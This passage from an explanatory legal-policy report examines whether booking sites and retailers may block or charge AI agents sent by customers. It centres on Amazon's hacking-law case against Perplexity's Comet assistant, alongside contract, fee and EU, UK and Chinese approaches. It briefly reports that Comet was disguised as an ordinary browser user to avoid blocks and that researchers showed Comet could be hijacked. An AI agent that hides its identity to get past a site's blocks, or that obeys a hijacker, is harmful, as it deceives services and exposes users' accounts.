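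Other insurers are limiting their coverage of AI. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, has offered them clauses that exclude generative AI from ordinary business liability policies. The booking site should check its own policy for such a clause, because a hotel with forty empty rooms may decide the site is easier to sue than the agent's operator.

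## May a service refuse or charge an agent that its own customer has sent?

The booking site's policies so far assume that it may set conditions for agents or refuse them. In the US it generally may, but a court ruling in August 2026 made it harder to sue an operator whose agent uses the site anyway. The ruling, in Amazon's case against Perplexity over the shopping assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser, depended on which computer contacted Amazon. The outcome could be different for agents built differently or in other countries.

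### Amazon's case against Perplexity

In November 2024, Amazon first asked Perplexity to stop sending shopping agents to its store, according to The Decoder's *A court battle over Perplexity's Comet agent*. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Perplexity later declined to label the assistant in its Comet browser, which would have let Amazon recognise and block it. Amazon accuses Perplexity of disguising the assistant as an ordinary Chrome user. On 31 October 2025, Amazon's lawyer sent a final demand, complaining that Perplexity had "persistently refused to operate transparently" (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Amazon sued four days later.

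Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, which allows both prosecutions and private lawsuits. It had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or went beyond the access it had, and obtained information from it. Amazon also had to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year. It made a similar claim under a California law.

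On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the case is decided. She found that Perplexity had permission from the customers to use their accounts, but not from Amazon. She also ordered Perplexity to destroy the data that Comet had collected, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. Amazon could easily prove the $5,000 loss because it had spent more than that on staff time to build tools that detect and block Comet, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*.

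The order never took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit put it on hold a week later. The court vacated it on 4 August. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on 10 September the court refused Amazon's request for a new hearing before 11 judges. The appeals judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the early evidence, and they sent the case back to the lower court, where it continues.

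### Who "accesses" a website?

The judges reasoned as follows:

1. The law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation. That means a person or a company, so the assistant, which is a tool, can't break it.
2. To access a computer is to enter it, and Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.
3. The customer's browser does contact Amazon's servers, so it is the customer who accesses them, with the assistant's help.
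4. Perplexity therefore probably didn't access Amazon's computers, and it doesn't matter whether Amazon had authorised it to.

They also pointed out that the same words define a crime, and that courts read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity were a hacker, customers who told Comet to buy something might be its accomplices. The California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one.

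Perplexity compared the assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. Amazon replied that Perplexity itself had described the assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper. The judges didn't choose between the two comparisons, according to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*.

Amazon made its best argument in its request for a new hearing. A customer may say only "order paper towels", and Perplexity's software then chooses Amazon, uses the customer's stored login and clicks through to the checkout. Amazon argued that this customer never chose to visit Amazon. The same is true of a traveller who asks for "a room in Lisbon" and doesn't care which site it comes from. One could answer that the traveller chose to hand over that decision, as people do when they click on the first search result. But the third step is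 more convincing when the customer has named the shop.

### The earlier Facebook case

Judge Chesney had followed *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016. Power ran a website where people could manage their accounts on several social networks, and its users gave it access to their Facebook accounts. Facebook told Power to stop and blocked its network address, but Power switched addresses and carried on. The court held that, after Facebook's demand, Power needed permission from Facebook as well as from the users. It compared Power to someone who has a friend's permission to open the friend's safe deposit box but brings a shotgun to the bank, which can still throw that person out.

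If this reasoning applied to Comet, Amazon would have won. The 2026 judges didn't overrule the Facebook case. They said the earlier court had assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers and had discussed only whether that access was authorised. They also considered a 2022 lower-court case about BrandTotal, whose browser extension collected data that Facebook had already sent to the user's computer.

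| Case | What contacted the website's servers | Did the company access them? |
|---|---|---|
| Power Ventures (2016) | Power's own systems | Yes, although the court assumed this |
| BrandTotal's extension (2022) | The user's browser | No |
| Comet (2026) | The user's browser, on Perplexity's instructions | Probably not |
| A hosted agent | The operator's computers | Undecided |

### Does the ruling cover hosted agents?

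A hosted agent's requests come from its operator's computers, so the second step of the court's reasoning doesn't apply to it. The judges said they weren't deciding whether, on other facts, Perplexity might control the assistant in a way that gave Perplexity access to Amazon's servers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) warns developers that agents carry more risk if they don't go through the user's computer.

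If a court found that the operator had accessed the booking site, it would then have to decide whether that access was authorised, and the Facebook case would be the obvious precedent. The site would have a strong claim if the operator had kept entering customers' accounts after the site told it to stay out. Its claim would be much weaker for pages that anyone can open, because the Ninth Circuit held in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022) that copying public data isn't access without authorisation. A hosted agent could therefore probably search for rooms safely but might break the law by opening the traveller's account.

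This makes the law depend on an engineering choice that the traveller may never notice. If Google's Gemini Spark switched from the traveller's browser to a remote one partway through a booking, Google might be safe under the hacking law before the switch and at risk after it. According to Manic, Amazon can no longer use that law against Meta's Muse, but this is less certain than it sounds because Muse reportedly runs on its own virtual machine.

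Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, proposes judging an agent's access by whose purposes it serves, regardless of where it runs. An operator whose agent follows the user's directions would have the user's permission to access the service, but would lose it by using that access for its own purposes. For example, an agent could book a room for a traveller, but its operator could not use the traveller's login to copy members' prices into its own database.

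This distinction is more sensible than one based on the browser's location, but it is harder for a service to apply because the booking site never sees what the traveller asked for. Wu replies that the site can examine the agent's requests and obtain the rest of the evidence in a lawsuit, but a small hotel may be unable to afford one.

Older cases don't settle the matter either. In a comment published with McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman recalls a case about video recorders that a cable company kept on its own premises. The court held that the customers made the recordings, because they pressed the button. But in 2007 Ticketmaster won a case against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy scarce tickets. As Goldman reads the facts, the brokers ran that software themselves. He expects courts to look closely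 at how much an operator does for its users, which would make results hard to predict and lawsuits expensive.

### What a service can still do

The ruling did not order Amazon to give Comet access. A service may still block agents, and Amazon blocked Muse 12 days after Meta launched it, according to International Business Times' *How America's Biggest Retailers Are Handling AI Agents* (2026).

Blocking an agent can leave its user relying on copied information. *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta's Muse* (Apetrei, 2026) reports that eBay has restricted some outside agents, and that in November The Verge found Muse sometimes sent users to other websites that had copied eBay's listings. If the booking site blocks an agent, the traveller may likewise end up reading last month's prices on another site.

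A service can also write rules for agents into its terms of use. The Ninth Circuit said in a footnote that its decision doesn't stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms for users. Enforcing its terms worked for LinkedIn. According to Ropes & Gray, LinkedIn lost to hiQ on the hacking law in the appeals court but later won on its user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban on hiQ's scraping.

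A contract, however, binds only those who have agreed to it. The traveller accepted the booking site's terms, but the operator may not have. Wilson Sonsini lists several claims that the Ninth Circuit left open and that could reach the operator directly. Each has its own difficulty:

| Measure | Whom it affects | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Technical block | Any agent that the site recognises | A local agent can look like its user |
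| Closing the account | The customer | The site loses the customer |
| Suing for breach of contract | The customer, or an operator that accepted the terms | The damages from one booking are tiny |
| Suing for interference with a contract | The operator | The site must show that the operator meant to disrupt its contract with the customer |
| Suing for trespass to computers | The operator | California requires some harm to the computers themselves |
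| Suing under copyright law for getting around a technical barrier | The operator | The barrier must protect copyrighted material |

Closing accounts is the simplest of these options, but services rarely want to do it. Amazon's terms allow it, but Wu found nothing in the court record to suggest that Amazon had closed any Comet user's account.

The wording of the terms also matters. According to The Decoder, Amazon's terms prohibit "data mining, robots, or similar extraction tools", which poorly describes an agent that makes purchases. eBay's more precise terms ban "buy-for-me agents" and AI bots that place orders without human review, so an agent that asks its user before buying might be allowed. The booking site could require agents in customer accounts to identify themselves and forbid them from evading blocks. It should not ban all automated tools, because that would include password managers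 and some software that disabled customers rely on.

A service can also set conditions for admitting agents. On 21 October, Walmart announced that it would let outside agents shop on its site. International Business Times reports that each agent gets its own profile in the customer's account, with a spending limit that the customer sets. These profiles give Walmart most of what a delegation token would.

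### Who should decide?

Amazon says apps that buy for customers should "respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate". It compares them to food delivery apps, which need a restaurant's agreement. Perplexity and Meta compare their agents to the customer, who doesn't need special permission to shop with a particular browser.

Each comparison fits some purchases. The agent does the work of a browser if the traveller asks for a room on a particular site. If the traveller asks for any room in Lisbon and the operator's software picks the site, the operator is more like a rival travel agency. It can send customers to whichever site treats it best, and a hotel has as much reason to care about the operator's terms as a restaurant has to care about a delivery app's.

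Security is the services' most respectable argument, but it didn't help Amazon much in court. Cooley reports that the appeals judges found Amazon's security concerns unconvincing and its other evidence of harm weak, including the possibility that the assistant would not choose the best price or product for a customer. However, the judges were assessing one early record, and Brave's researchers had already shown in 2025 that someone could hijack Comet. A bank with evidence of similar attacks on its customers' accounts might do better.

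Amazon has advertising revenue at stake. It earned about $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*, and Perplexity told the court that "AI agents don't have eyeballs". Amazon also has to identify automated visits before it bills advertisers, which costs it money even if the agent behaves perfectly. Goswami (2026), in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, predicts that retailers that sell advertising or pitch extra products to their customers will keep agents out.

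A shop is entitled to protect its income, but customers don't have to give it their attention. People may walk past the displays in a supermarket or send a friend with a list. The shop can respond by raising its prices or charging the agent. If Amazon's only problem were lost advertising, it could set a price for access, as Yelp has.

User advocates worry that letting a website turn its objection into a hacking claim would threaten other tools. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which filed a brief jointly with the ACLU, a civil liberties group, points out that journalists and researchers study platforms with software that uses volunteers' accounts. EFF says that large companies too often use the hacking law to bully developers of helpful tools, and that this risk often comes up when it advises those developers. These are good reasons to keep criminal law out of the dispute, but they don't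 show that a hotel must accept every agent.

The other worry is that large platforms will shut out competitors and keep the business for their own agents. Amazon already runs its own agent, Buy for Me, and Wu cites a January report that some brands were upset to find their products in it without their permission. The kitchenware retailer Williams Sonoma has banned outside agents from its website but kept its own assistant, Olive, according to KQED's *Too Many Bots in the Kitchen?* (2026).

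US competition law probably won't prevent this by itself, because it generally lets even large companies choose whom they deal with. A narrower rule could require a dominant platform to hold outside agents to the same safety standards as its own. Amazon could insist on identification and spending limits but couldn't refuse an agent that met them. The rule makes little sense for a small hotel, whose guests can easily book elsewhere if it turns their agents away. The rule would also need a regulator to decide which standards are really about safety because, as Goldman notes, website owners tend to claim more control than they need.

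### Charging instead of refusing

A service can charge an agent's operator in several ways. Yelp sells a data licence. A shop could take a fee on each purchase or charge for every page.

Charging by the page can be automatic. Web servers have a standard reply, numbered 402, that means "payment required":

1. The agent requests a page.
2. The site sends the 402 reply with a price, such as €0.01.
3. If the price is within the operator's limit, the agent repeats the request with an agreement to pay.
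4. The site sends the page, and a billing company collects the money from the operator.

Cloudflare began testing such a system, called pay per crawl, in July 2025. As the name suggests, it was for crawlers.

A per-page fee suits agents less well. Suppose an agent compares twelve booking sites, loads 25 pages on each and books on one. At €0.01 a page, it pays each site €0.25, or €3 in total. If each agent booking brings €8 in extra profit, the figure used earlier, a visit with a one-in-twelve chance of a booking is worth about €0.67 to the site. The fee raises this to €0.92, but the site earns less than it would without the fee if more than 27% of the agents go elsewhere to avoid paying. It would do better to make the first 30 pages free, so that the agent pays nothing and a crawler that copies 5,000 hotel pages still pays almost €50.

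Fees also depend on identification, because a site can't bill an operator it doesn't know. The site collects no fee for an agent that passes for a person, so a high price would give operators another reason to hide their agents.

Sometimes the service pays the operator instead. When OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it charged merchants a small fee on completed sales. Who pays probably depends on which side needs the other more. An agent can't easily get Yelp's reviews elsewhere, but it could buy a small shop's products from many other sellers. A hotel-booking site is closer to the small shop, because its competitors list most of the same hotels.

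### The EU, the UK and China

European banks have less freedom to refuse than American ones. Since 2018, the EU's second Payment Services Directive has required banks to let licensed companies read a customer's payment account or start payments from it if the customer agrees. The bank can't require the company to sign a contract first, which in practice rules out a fee. It can refuse a company if it has evidence of unauthorised or fraudulent access. The company must identify itself to the bank each time, so it can't pretend to be the customer. British law has essentially the same rules.

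An AI company without a licence has no such right, but it could work through a licensed company. The system shows that a law can require banks to provide access without making them accept shared passwords. It also relies on regulators to approve every participating company, which would be excessive for agents that book hotel rooms.

Travel sites in the EU have more control. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), a Dutch website that compared budget flights and booked them for a commission had taken data from Ryanair's site, whose terms prohibited this. The EU's Court of Justice held that EU database law doesn't prevent a company from imposing such terms when its database has no special legal protection. National contract law determines whether the terms are binding. A travel site could try to enforce similar terms against an agent's operator that has accepted them.

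The EU's Digital Markets Act requires a few very large platforms, including Amazon's marketplace, to give customers, or companies they authorise, continuous access to the customers' data. An agent could use this access to fetch a customer's order history. But the duty covers only data, so it doesn't clearly require Amazon to let the agent buy anything.

Perplexity's winning argument might fail in the UK. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers anyone who causes "a computer" to perform a function in order to gain access that they know is unauthorised. An operator that sends instructions to a traveller's laptop arguably causes a computer to perform a function, even if its own servers never contact the booking site. A British court would then have to decide whether the traveller's consent is enough or the site's is needed too, a question the Ninth Circuit avoided.

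A similar dispute arose in China in December 2025, when ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, released an AI assistant built into a ZTE phone. The assistant operated other companies' apps by reading the screen and tapping on it. Within days, users complained that WeChat, the country's dominant messaging app, was logging them out. ByteDance stopped the assistant from using WeChat, and then restricted what it could do in financial apps and some games.

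Both sides could have cited China's unfair competition law, which the government had updated that October. It forbids companies to bypass technical protections to obtain a competitor's data, but it also forbids them to maliciously make their products incompatible with a competitor's. ByteDance backed down before any court had ruled on which prohibition applied. WeChat could log users out for using an agent because few people in China would give up WeChat for a new assistant. A hotel site that did the same would mostly send travellers to its competitors.
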